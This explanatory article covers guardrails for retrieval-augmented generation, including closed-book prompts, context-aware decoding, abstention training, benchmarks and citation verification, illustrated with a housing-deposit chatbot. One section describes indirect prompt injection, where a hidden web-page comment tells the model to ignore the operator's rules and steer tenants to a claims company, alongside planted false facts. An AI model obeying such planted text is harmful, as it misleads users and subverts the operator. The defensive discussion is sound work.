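# Grounding guardrails for retrieval-augmented generation: closed-book rules, citation verification and abstention

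## How retrieval-augmented answers go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search component and a language model to answer questions. The search component, or retriever, finds text relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer with that text in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wanted to remedy a weakness of language models working alone. A model learns many facts in training, but nobody can easily correct or extend them afterwards or trace an answer to its source, and the model sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. With a document collection, an operator can replace an outdated page, and a reader can open the page behind an answer.

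RAG makes invented answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it adds the risk that the system will repeat errors in its documents. A guardrail here is any rule, check or filter that an operator adds to stop the system from inventing an answer or passing on a false one.

### From question to answer

Suppose a tenant asks a housing-advice chatbot, "When do I get my deposit back?" The chatbot searches a few thousand pages of statutes, official leaflets and advice articles. Under the law where the tenant lives, a landlord has 21 days from the end of the tenancy to return the deposit, or 45 days if the landlord intends to deduct money for damage. (Both figures are fictitious.)

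Before the tenant types anything, the operator's software has split every document into passages, because whole documents are too long and too mixed in content to search well. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each. The title helps because splitting can separate a sentence from the words that identify its subject. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the retriever failed to return it. Splitting the tenancy statute could similarly separate the 21-day rule from its exception.

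The software then indexes the passages, and there are two main ways to do it. An index for word overlap works like the index of a book: it lists, for every word, the passages that contain it. A scoring formula, most often one called BM25, then ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and rare words count for more than common ones. The alternative is embedding similarity. Here a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding (768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), and another encoder does the same to the question. The score of a passage p for a question q is

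sim(q, p) = E(q) · F(p)

where E and F are the two encoders and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training on pairs of questions and passages raises the score of passages that answer the question above the score of those that do not. Since F(p) does not depend on the question, the system can compute it for the whole collection in advance. When a question arrives, the retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is some small number that the operator chooses.

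The two methods miss different passages. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", whose answer is in a sentence about the "villain Sauron". Word overlap can easily miss that sentence because it shares few words with the question, while an encoder can place "bad guy" near "villain". The tenant has the same problem if the statute reads "the lessor shall refund the security within 21 days". Word overlap does better when the exact term matters, such as a section number, and an operator can add the two scores together. Many systems also have a reranker, another model that reads each retrieved passage alongside the question and forwards only the best few.

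Next, the software pastes the surviving passages into the model's input, together with the tenant's question and the operator's instructions. This affects security because, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The operator's rules and a paragraph from a stranger's website reach the model as one run of text.

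Finally the model generates the answer, one word or fragment of a word at a time. In the original design of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of an answer y to a question x is, in slightly simplified notation,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ r(z | x) · g(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k retrieved passages z, r is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and g is the probability that the generating model assigns to the answer when it has that passage in its input. It is a weighted average over passages. A common later design puts all the passages into one input and drops the sum. In either design, g depends on everything the model learned in training as well as on z, and nothing in the arithmetic confines the answer to the passages. Lewis and colleagues counted this a strength, because the model could still produce a reasonable answer where Wikipedia had none. A tenant who needs the local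 deadline may see it differently.

### Five ways to get the deposit wrong

Errors early in the pipeline tend to cause others later. The passage with the deadline may never reach the model, because the retriever may miss the statute's old-fashioned vocabulary or the reranker may drop the passage after the retriever finds it. Leung and colleagues, who classify RAG errors by the step that causes them, give an example of a reranker error. Asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the system named the one who received four years, after the reranker had discarded the passage showing that the other received eight. The tenant's chatbot might be left with a leaflet that explains how to lodge a deposit but not how to recover one. The best available response would then be "I could not find this", but the model may instead answer as if the leaflet covered the question.

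A system can also retrieve the right passage and misread it. The statute passage contains both deadlines, but the chatbot gives the wrong one, "45 days," to a tenant whose landlord claims no damage. In an example collected by Leung and colleagues, a system was asked about the sentences of two defendants and replied with one man's prison term and the other's right to appeal within 30 days. Every phrase in such an answer has a counterpart in the documents, so the error is hard to spot for any person or program that checks only for matching words.

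The model may also fill a gap in the passages with something it learned in training. If the passages give no deadline, the chatbot may answer "30 days" because its training text often gave that figure for other places. Leung and colleagues asked their system for a company's total liabilities when the documents didn't contain that total. The system applied general accounting concepts to a few sums of money and arrived at 85 million dollars.

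RAG systems often attach a reference to each sentence so that the reader can check it, but the reference can be wrong even when the sentence is right. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital and already has the answer from training. It may cite a document about Berlin's night-life just because the document contains the word "Berlin". The chatbot could likewise give the tenant the correct 21 days and cite a passage on photographing the flat before moving out. This would puzzle a tenant who opened the passage, while a tenant who didn't would trust the answer more than the evidence warrants and have nothing useful to show the landlord.

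The last failure occurs when every component works but the source is false. The retriever finds a passage on the return of deposits, the model interprets it correctly, and the citation points to the right place. But the passage may come from a leaflet written before a reform, when the deadline was 14 days, or from a page that somebody planted. Leung and colleagues deliberately leave faulty and hostile documents out of their classification, which is reasonable for engineers debugging a pipeline, but a system could avoid every error on their list and still mislead the tenant.

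### Grounded, correct and fabricated

A claim is grounded when the supplied passages support it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing whether an ordinary listener would accept "According to P, s", where P is the passages and s is the sentence. The sentence must include enough context to be tested. "21 days" is not enough on its own, but the test can be applied to the claim that a landlord in a particular place who makes no deductions has 21 days from the end of the tenancy to return the deposit. The listener may do some reasoning. If P gives a musician's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a sentence giving his correct age at its release passes the test even though P doesn't state his age.

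The test is silent on whether P is true. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measurement, and they avoid judging the truth of the sentence itself. Whether an answer is correct, that is, whether it fits the facts, is therefore an independent matter, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The model has the statute in its input and answers "21 days". | The model has the old leaflet in its input and answers "14 days". |
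| **Ungrounded** | No passage contains a deadline; the model recalls "21 days" from training. | No passage contains a deadline; the model produces "30 days". |

An ungrounded claim becomes a fabrication when the answer presents it as though a supplied passage supported it, for instance by attaching a citation. A fabrication can therefore happen to be true. Usage varies. Leung and colleagues distinguish fabricated content from reliance on the model's own knowledge, which may be factual. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating applications of language models, defines "grounded" more broadly to include support from a verifiable outside reference. The narrower definition, which counts only support from the supplied passages, is more useful for guardrails because those passages are usually all that an automatic checker has to compare the answer with.

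An ungrounded answer can be a problem even when it is correct, because it may not change when the source document does. A test that scores only correctness cannot detect this problem. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes that in existing tests of geographic reasoning, a model that ignores the supplied material and happens to be right scores as well as one that uses it. Suppose the legislature shortens the 21-day deadline next year and the operator updates the statute page. A chatbot that reads the page will change its answer, but one that recalls the figure from training will still give 21 days, perhaps citing the page that now contradicts it.

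### False facts and hidden instructions

Someone who wants to mislead the tenant through the documents can plant either a false fact or a command. A planted false fact is a wrong statement in ordinary prose that contains no command, such as an article saying that a January reform gave landlords 90 days. A model that repeats it is relying on what the retriever returns, as the operator designed it to do.

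A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model. It might sit in an invisible comment in the code of a web page that displays an accurate leaflet, and tell the model to ignore the operator's rules and refer every tenant to a particular claims company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that it is indirect because the instruction enters through the retrieved documents and not through the user's question. According to NIST, the attacker must be able to alter an outside source that the system will later read, and the attack works because the model receives data and instructions through a single channel.

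Instructions and false statements in retrieved passages call for different defences. An instruction is often out of place in its context, and a filter can look for that. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) gives the example "Delete all previous output", which belongs in the manual of a disk utility but not in a news story. Rai's filter therefore reads the question and the passages together. A false deadline does not look out of place, because it is on topic, has the right tone and answers the question. Rai treats such fluent false statements as outside the filter's scope. To catch one, a system needs other evidence, such as passages that disagree, a reason to doubt the source, or knowledge from elsewhere.

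### Where the guardrails act

Some guardrails act before retrieval. The operator decides which documents may enter the collection and who may edit them, and can strip invisible text from web pages before adding them. Between retrieval and generation, a filter can remove suspect passages. Rai's filter works at this stage, as does the defence against planted false facts in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025). A system can also check at this stage whether the passages hold enough information to answer the question. During generation, instructions or special training steer the model towards the passages and require it to cite them. After generation, a verifier, which may be another model or a fixed rule, compares the finished sentences with the passages, and the system can withhold a poorly supported answer.

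A guardrail's position in the pipeline limits what it can do. A verifier at the end may well flag "30 days" as unsupported by any retrieved passage, but it cannot supply the missing statute. It will also accept "14 days" if the retrieved passage is the old leaflet, because the leaflet supports that figure.

Designers of these systems differ over what to rely on. Some restrict the model to its documents, so that it either answers from the passages or says that they lack the answer. Others doubt that the model will obey, and check each citation before the user sees it. Others emphasize abstention, where the system declines to answer if the evidence is too weak or its confidence too low. Still others treat every retrieved passage as possibly false or malicious. Most systems combine these approaches. The tenant's chatbot might search only official sources, instruct the model to keep to them,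 check the citation, and send the tenant to a human adviser if the check fails.

The rule that a model must answer only from its supplied documents is often called the closed-book rule. The name is confusing because "closed-book" has meant nearly the opposite in question-answering research since 2020. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) used it for a model that answers without any documents, like a student who has memorised the material for an exam. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) still uses the term this way, describing a test without supporting text as a closed-book setting. Under the closed-book rule, the tenant's chatbot is instead taking an open-book exam in which everything it writes must come from the supplied passages.

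## Binding the answer to the retrieved documents

The most direct guardrail against made-up answers is the closed-book rule, which requires the model to answer only from the retrieved passages or reply that the passages don't contain the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish wording for this rule in their developer guides. An operator can put the rule in the prompt, adjust decoding to favor the passages, or train the model to rely on them.

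### The case for the rule

When an answer comes only from known documents, people can audit it. If a tenant complains about a wrong deadline, the operator can open the passages and see whether the chatbot misread the statute or the page was out of date. If the model answered from its own knowledge, the operator has no passages to check. In *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic advises developers to have Claude cite a quote and a source for each claim so that someone can check the response.

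The rule also keeps answers current, since replacing an outdated page helps the tenant only if the model answers from the new one. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the language model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times the country had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was right when its training data was collected.

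Restricting answers to supplied documents also lets an organisation approve the source material. Its lawyers can read a collection of leaflets and sign it off, but nobody can review everything a model absorbed in training. One of Anthropic's sample prompts is for a company that wants a press release written solely from its own product briefs and market reports. Claude must check the draft and delete every claim for which it finds no supporting quote, including claims that may well be true but that the company did not decide to make.

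The drawback is that the chatbot will sometimes withhold a correct answer it could have recalled. A defender of the rule can reply that if the chatbot recalls "21 days" or "30 days", neither the tenant nor the operator can tell whether the figure is right, so even a correct recalled answer is unsafe to rely on.

OpenAI and Google recommend the rule only for some applications. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* offers a choice of two clauses, one that restricts the model to the documents and one that lets it add basic knowledge when it is confident. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has the strictest wording, but Google offers it for cases where the supplied text departs from real-world facts. A model that follows the rule will also repeat any false statements in the documents.

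### Writing the rule into the prompt

A closed-book prompt for the tenant's chatbot might read:

> Use only the documents below. If they do not contain the answer, reply "I could not find this in our documents", even if the user insists. You may calculate and draw conclusions from the documents, but do not add outside facts. Before you answer, copy out the sentences you rely on.

The opening sentence bars the model from using its own knowledge. The next one gives it something to write when the passages don't help, because a prompt that only asks for an answer encourages guessing. Anthropic claims that explicit permission to say "I don't know" can "drastically reduce false information", though it gives no figures. OpenAI prescribes an exact refusal sentence, which lets the operator's software recognise a refusal and pass the tenant to a human adviser. OpenAI also tells the model to keep refusing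 if the user insists, because a tenant who types "just give me your best guess" is adding a conflicting instruction.

The clause about calculation is there because a stricter one rules out answers that the documents support. Google warns that a blanket "do not infer" can stop a model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the supplied text. Yet the strict-grounding prompt in the same guide forbids the model to infer anything and requires it to report facts exactly as they appear. A chatbot that followed that prompt literally could quote the 21-day rule to a tenant who moved out on 3 March but could not tell her that the deadline is 24 March. That answer is grounded by the test of Rashkin and colleagues, which allows some reasoning.

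For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), Anthropic suggests having the model first extract exact quotes and then work only from those. If it finds nothing relevant, it should say so. The quotes narrow down what the rest of the answer should depend on, and readers can look them up in the documents.

The rule's position in the prompt also matters, and the advice on it conflicts. Google warns that Gemini 3 may drop a prohibition that comes too early in a complex prompt, and recommends putting critical restrictions at the end. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 did best with instructions both before and after a long set of documents, and that instructions given only once worked better before the documents than after. An operator therefore has to test the placement on the model in use, and again after an upgrade. With GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's APIs began placing the developer's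 top-level instructions after the rest of the input, according to the company's *Using GPT-6.2*.

### Favouring the passages word by word

An operator who controls the model's software can intervene in the choice of each word. Before a model produces a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate, and a higher score means a higher probability. In context-aware decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, the model computes these scores twice, once with the passages in its input and once without them. The second set shows what the model would write from its own knowledge. The method then combines the two:

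score = (1 + a) × logit with passages − a × logit without passages

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the chatbot is about to state the deadline in its answer. Candidate A is "30", the figure it learned in training, and candidate B is "21", the figure in the statute.

| Candidate | Logit with passages | Logit without passages | Score at a = 1 |
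|---|---|---|---|
| A ("30") | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| B ("21") | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.0 = 3.0 |

The statute lowers the score for "30" from 3.0 to 2.0 and raises the score for "21" from 0.0 to 1.5, but ordinary decoding would still give "30" a probability of 62% and "21" 38% if these were the only candidates. The formula exaggerates the shift that the passages caused. At a = 1, the probability of "21" rises to 88%, and any a above 0.2 is enough to change the choice in this example. If the passages don't change the scores, the two terms cancel out and the formula doesn't change them either, whatever the value of a.

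Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose documents they expected the model to resist. In one dataset, NQ-Swap, a random name replaces the correct one in each document, and the model scores only if it gives the replacement. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters did so on 9.6% of questions under ordinary decoding and on 37.7% with the adjustment at a = 1, a large gain that still left most answers wrong. The larger version of FLAN-T5, a model further trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0% and rose to 77.1%. On the same questions with unaltered documents, it fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to FLAN-T5 having already been trained on that dataset. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a later attempt to prevent regressions.

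All these models are old, and the gain for a current one may be nearer to FLAN-T5's than to LLaMA's. Many operators could not test this, because the method needs the scores of the candidate words at every step, and OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 does not support the settings that return word probabilities. Operators who run a model on their own machines can still use the method if they have the capacity for the second computation. The method also has no way to decline to answer. If the passages contain no deadline, the formula will still pick some word, and it will amplify whatever effect an irrelevant leaflet had on the scores.

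### Training a model to keep to its evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before answering. They used questions about scientific papers from the QASPER dataset and questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. Both datasets mark the passages and the key sentences that support each answer.

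The training data had to include questions whose passages lack the answer, without making those questions too easy to spot. If the researchers had paired half the questions with perfect evidence and the other half with random text, the model could have learned to detect random text. So they ran several retrievers on each question, including word overlap, embeddings and embeddings with a reranker, and edited the results. For half the questions, they made sure the results included the supporting passage, substituting it for the lowest-ranked one if necessary. For the other half, they replaced the supporting passage with a distracting one. Neither edit changed the number of passages or the order of the remaining ones.

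In training, the model wrote eight responses to each question. A response that scored above the average of its group became more likely, and one below the average less likely. The scoring worked in steps:

- A response must either quote its evidence or declare that the evidence is insufficient, and then give its answer in a marked field. One that breaks this format scores 0 and goes no further.
- A correctly formatted response earns 0.5. If it makes the wrong choice between quoting and declaring, it stops there.
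- The right choice adds 1, for a total of 1.5.
- If the right choice was to quote, the response earns more according to how closely its quotation and its answer overlap with the reference versions.

If a chatbot retrieved only the leaflet on lodging a deposit for the tenant's question, it would score 1.5 for declaring the evidence insufficient and 0.5 for quoting the leaflet and answering "21 days", even though 21 days is correct. After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still answer from its own knowledge with a warning, but that answer doesn't affect the score, whether right or wrong. GRACE is therefore looser than the closed-book rule. An operator who wants to enforce that rule can have the software suppress whatever follows the declaration, which the marked format makes easy.

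In the main test, an embedding retriever supplied three passages per question. The prompt for the untrained models included three worked examples, one of them a refusal. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model and dataset | Correct when the evidence was there, before and after training | Flagged missing evidence, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
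| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On QASPER, training had the effect an operator would want, with little downside. In the last row, untrained Llama refused so many HotpotQA questions that it answered few correctly even when given the evidence. Training fixed this and raised the average of the two rates, but the model now failed to flag more than half of the questions whose evidence was missing. Zhao and colleagues describe Llama's results as following a similar trend to Qwen's, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

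The gains also seem to depend on test questions resembling the training data. When Zhao and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other, overall accuracy with the same retriever was 78.0%, compared with 77.8% for untrained Qwen on what appears, from the question counts, to be the same test. They ran each experiment only once, on small models, and their method needs training questions with the supporting sentences marked.

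Their comparisons show how closely a model's behaviour follows its reward. ARENA, an earlier method, has a reward that makes no allowance for missing evidence, and its 8-billion-parameter model flagged almost none of the unanswerable questions on either dataset. Another method, TrustAlign, produced a model of the same size that refused 98% of the unanswerable questions on QASPER but answered only 10% of the answerable ones correctly. Zhao and colleagues also tried a variant of their own reward that gave credit only for exact matches. The model trained with it was as accurate on HotpotQA as before, at about 92%, but the overlap between its quotations and the reference evidence fell from 70% to 22%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop, which makes the answers harder to audit.

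### How well recent models comply

Researchers at Google introduced a test of closed-book prompts in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Each item has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can satisfy, and an instruction to answer only from the document. One item supplies a legal text on federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what one of the appeal courts concluded. In the original version, three language models judged the responses. A response fails if any of its factual claims lacks support in the document. It also fails if it evades the request, for example by saying that the company "faced challenges" when asked why revenue fell.

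Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the items, replaced the three judges with two newer ones and scored 15 models in December 2025. They also measured how well each model recalled facts without any documents. Some of their results:

| Model | Passed with a supplied document | Correct from its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
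| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The best model failed about one item in four, even though its input included the right document and an explicit instruction to keep to it. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept to the document less well, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Knowing more and keeping to a text seem to be separate abilities. The scores predate GPT-6.2 and the other models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

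The percentages are also less precise than they look. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had accepted 79%. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 responses that people had rejected, while GPT-5 passed 22 of those but rejected 69 of the 252 that people had accepted. On average, the judges would have passed 70% of the responses, so the scores in the table may be somewhat too low. Both judges also rank near the top of the table themselves, and models tend to give their own output higher scores, which is why the researchers used two.

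The test covers only half of the closed-book rule. Every request has an answer in its document, so a high score doesn't show whether the model would decline when the answer is missing.

### An instruction is only a request

OpenAI writes that a single firm sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct GPT-4.1's behaviour, but the model passed fewer than half of the FACTS items. Some of those failures were probably evasive answers or mistakes by the judges, but the failure rate is high enough to make an operator cautious about relying on one sentence. Google warns that Gemini 3 may use its own knowledge even where it conflicts with the supplied text, for example when the text contradicts well-known facts. In an October 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic cautioned that its techniques reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them.

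Part of the reason is that a model cannot read without using what it learned in training. To connect the tenant's question with "the lessor shall refund the security within 21 days", the chatbot has to know that a lessor is a landlord and that the security is the deposit. Google's strict prompt forbids the model to use its "own knowledge or common sense", but a model that fully complied would not understand the statute. The model learned "30 days" in the same training that taught it the meaning of "lessor", and no setting turns off only the former. Like the retrieved passages, the instruction makes "30 days" less likely by changing the input from which the model computes its probabilities.

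Other text in the prompt can outweigh an instruction to abstain. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompting method called SuRe, which has the model summarise the passages in support of candidate answers, and they added an instruction to abstain to any method that lacked one. DeepSeek-chat flagged 76% of the HotpotQA questions whose evidence was missing when given a plain prompt, but only 1% with SuRe. They think this happened because SuRe presupposes that the passages contain an answer. Misleading passages, as opposed to merely insufficient ones, can also lead a model to answer despite an instruction to abstain.

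A closed-book prompt can't detect when the model breaks its rule. The model can leave out the refusal sentence and write "30 days" as fluently as it would without the prompt. Anthropic's procedure has the model find a quote for every claim and delete claims without one, so the model that wrote the draft also checks it. To learn whether the chatbot kept to the retrieved passages, the operator needs a separate check that compares the finished answer with them.

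## Checking each citation before the answer is delivered

A verifier can make this comparison one sentence at a time, checking whether the cited passage supports each sentence of the finished answer. This is easier than answering the tenant's question, because the verifier doesn't have to search for or compose anything. The check also works whatever the source of an unsupported claim. No supplied passage contains "30 days", whether the figure came from training or from a guess, and the verifier can detect that before the tenant sees the answer. Operators can add such a check even to a commercial model whose internals they can't access.

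Checking citations slows the system down. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that plan their own steps, estimates that drafting an answer and then verifying it doubles the response time.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) split answers into sentences because they observed that almost every sentence a model writes contains information that needs a citation.

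A sentence can be only partly right, however. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentioned the 15 years but not the arrest date. A verifier that treats the sentence as one unit has to accept or reject both facts together, so many systems first break answers into smaller claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues do this with fixed rules, but the rules left this sentence whole. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to split answers and retries up to three times if the software cannot read the result.

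Splitting too finely causes a different problem. If the chatbot writes "The landlord has 45 days if he intends to deduct money for damage", the splitter may drop the condition and produce the claim "The landlord has 45 days". The statute does not support that claim, so the verifier will reject part of a correct answer.

### From a valid citation to a supported claim

The software first checks that each cited passage is in the list of passages it gave the model. This check is reliable and takes little compute, but it catches only invented references. A citation to the leaflet on photographing the flat passes even if the leaflet doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

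Judging support is harder, and the cheapest method is to count shared words. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, a system for answering questions about legal documents, use the formula

overlap = (distinct words of the sentence that also occur in the cited passage) / (distinct words of the sentence)

Suppose the chatbot writes "The landlord must return deposits within 30 days" and cites the old leaflet, which reads "The landlord must return deposits within 14 days". Seven of the eight words match, so the overlap is 7/8 = 0.875, well above the 0.10 that CiteGuard-RAG requires. Ignoring common words such as "the", "must" and "within" lowers the overlap only to 4/5 = 0.80, because the formula gives the number of days no more weight than any other word.

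Embedding similarity compares the two texts as lists of numbers, as a retriever does with a question and a passage. It can match "return the deposit" with "refund the security", which word overlap would miss. But it mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so a claim can score well against a passage that contradicts it. The system in *Conformal Factuality Control* multiplies the claim's similarity to a passage by the question's similarity to that passage, and takes the highest product over all passages. The claim of 30 days would probably score well, because the old leaflet closely matches both the claim and the tenant's question.

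An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first makes the second true. Gao and colleagues use one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. In principle, such a model should reject "30 days" when the passage gives 14. Results from Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, suggest that it may not. They replaced a value, typically a date, in every retrieved passage with a false one and asked a model the question again. If it repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Six open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims.

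One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 35 such claims, all with citations, but none of the cited passages contained the claimed value. Yet an entailment model gave these claims a higher average score (0.329) than claims taken from the passages (0.214), and it separated the two groups about as well as chance. Three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with what they wrote. That may explain why support checks miss the problem in ordinary use. It doesn't explain this result, because no passage agreed with the claims and the entailment models still failed to detect a plain contradiction.

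The remaining option is to ask a general language model whether the passage supports the claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues turn the reply into a score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.75, and the claim passes the threshold of 0.50. This kind of judge can take a long document as input, but it costs more to run. Different verifiers also often give different verdicts on the same claim.

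Simple rules can cover some of these gaps. Mulakkayala and colleagues accept a corrected claim only if every number, date and name in it appears in the source. This rule would catch "30 days" in the chatbot's first draft, but it would miss "45 days" in an answer to a tenant whose landlord claims no damage, because the statute contains that figure as well as the correct one.

### What to do with a claim that fails

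*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes claims that a passage refutes from claims that it leaves ungrounded. The old leaflet refutes "30 days" because it gives a different deadline, while the photography leaflet leaves the claim ungrounded because it gives none. If a passage refutes the claim, the system has a replacement figure, although in this case that figure is out of date. If the claim is ungrounded, the system can look for support in the other retrieved passages and move the citation if it finds some. *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models* describes a related technique, in which the model finds sentences that lack a citation and adds one.

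When no passage supports the claim, the system has to change the answer, warn the reader or refuse. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of changing it. They used 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A verifier then picked out 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers for repair. The first method deleted these claims. The second replaced each one with the best-matching text from the source where it could, and deleted the rest. The third had a language model rewrite the claim, falling back on source text and then on deletion if the rewrite failed its checks. Three language models then judged the results. These are the figures from one of them, Llama-3.1-70B:

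| Treatment of failed claims | Claims kept | Answers still judged to have unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the treatments in this order, but their percentages differed widely. Deletion comes out best partly because a shorter answer contains less to criticize, and as Mulakkayala and colleagues point out, a system can improve its result on this measure to any level by deleting more. Keeping text doesn't prove that an answer is good either. In one answer about a restaurant, the second method replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence from the source about the menu, and the replacement counted as a kept claim.

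The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, in which human annotators had found no unsupported content. It did this because the verifier often rejected supported claims. Among the decisions that the researchers could match to human annotations, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it rejected were unsupported.

An operator could flag doubtful claims instead of changing them. Abbas and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. Suppose that missing a bad claim does c times as much harm as flagging a sound one, and that a flag is right with probability p. The expected benefit of a flag is then pc − (1 − p), which is positive only if

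p > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing an error and flagging a sound claim are equally harmful, at least half the verifier's flags must be right for flagging to be worthwhile. If only 40% are right, a missed error must be more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless warning. That seems likely for a tenant who may act on a wrong deadline. Deleting a sound claim does more harm than flagging it, because the tenant cannot judge a claim she never sees, so deletion requires a more accurate verifier.

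### Citation recall and precision

ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, measures how well an answer's citations support it. Its 3,000 questions come from three datasets, and its sources are Wikipedia or web pages split into 100-word passages. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found nine later studies that reused it.

Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

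Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 1 if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence, but the sentence's other cited passages together do.

Suppose the chatbot gives the tenant three sentences with four citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall score | Precision scores |
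|---|---|---|---|
| "A landlord who makes no deductions must return the deposit within 21 days of the end of the tenancy." | Statute; photography leaflet | 1 | Statute 1; leaflet 0 |
| "A landlord who intends to deduct money for damage has 45 days." | Statute | 1 | Statute 1 |
| "A late landlord must pay you double." | Photography leaflet | 0 | Leaflet 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. In the first row, the leaflet is irrelevant because it doesn't support the sentence alone and the statute is enough without it. If a sentence needed two passages together, removing either one would break the support, so both citations would score 1. Researchers often combine the two measures into a single number, the citation F1:

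F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 57%.

Under these definitions, if one passage supports half of a sentence and another supports all of it, the citation to the first counts as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. The study's human raters did give credit for partial support.

In 2023, ChatGPT reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on ASQA, the ALCE dataset of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, which has open-ended "how" and "why" questions, both were around 50%. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the measures are still in use. A system can score almost perfectly on them by copying out the top retrieved passage and citing it, so ALCE also measures whether the answer is fluent and correct.

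### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A model can write its citations as it writes the answer, or the system can attach them to a finished draft. Citing during generation takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it depends on the model following the required format. Attaching citations afterwards works with models that haven't been trained to cite, but adds a second step.

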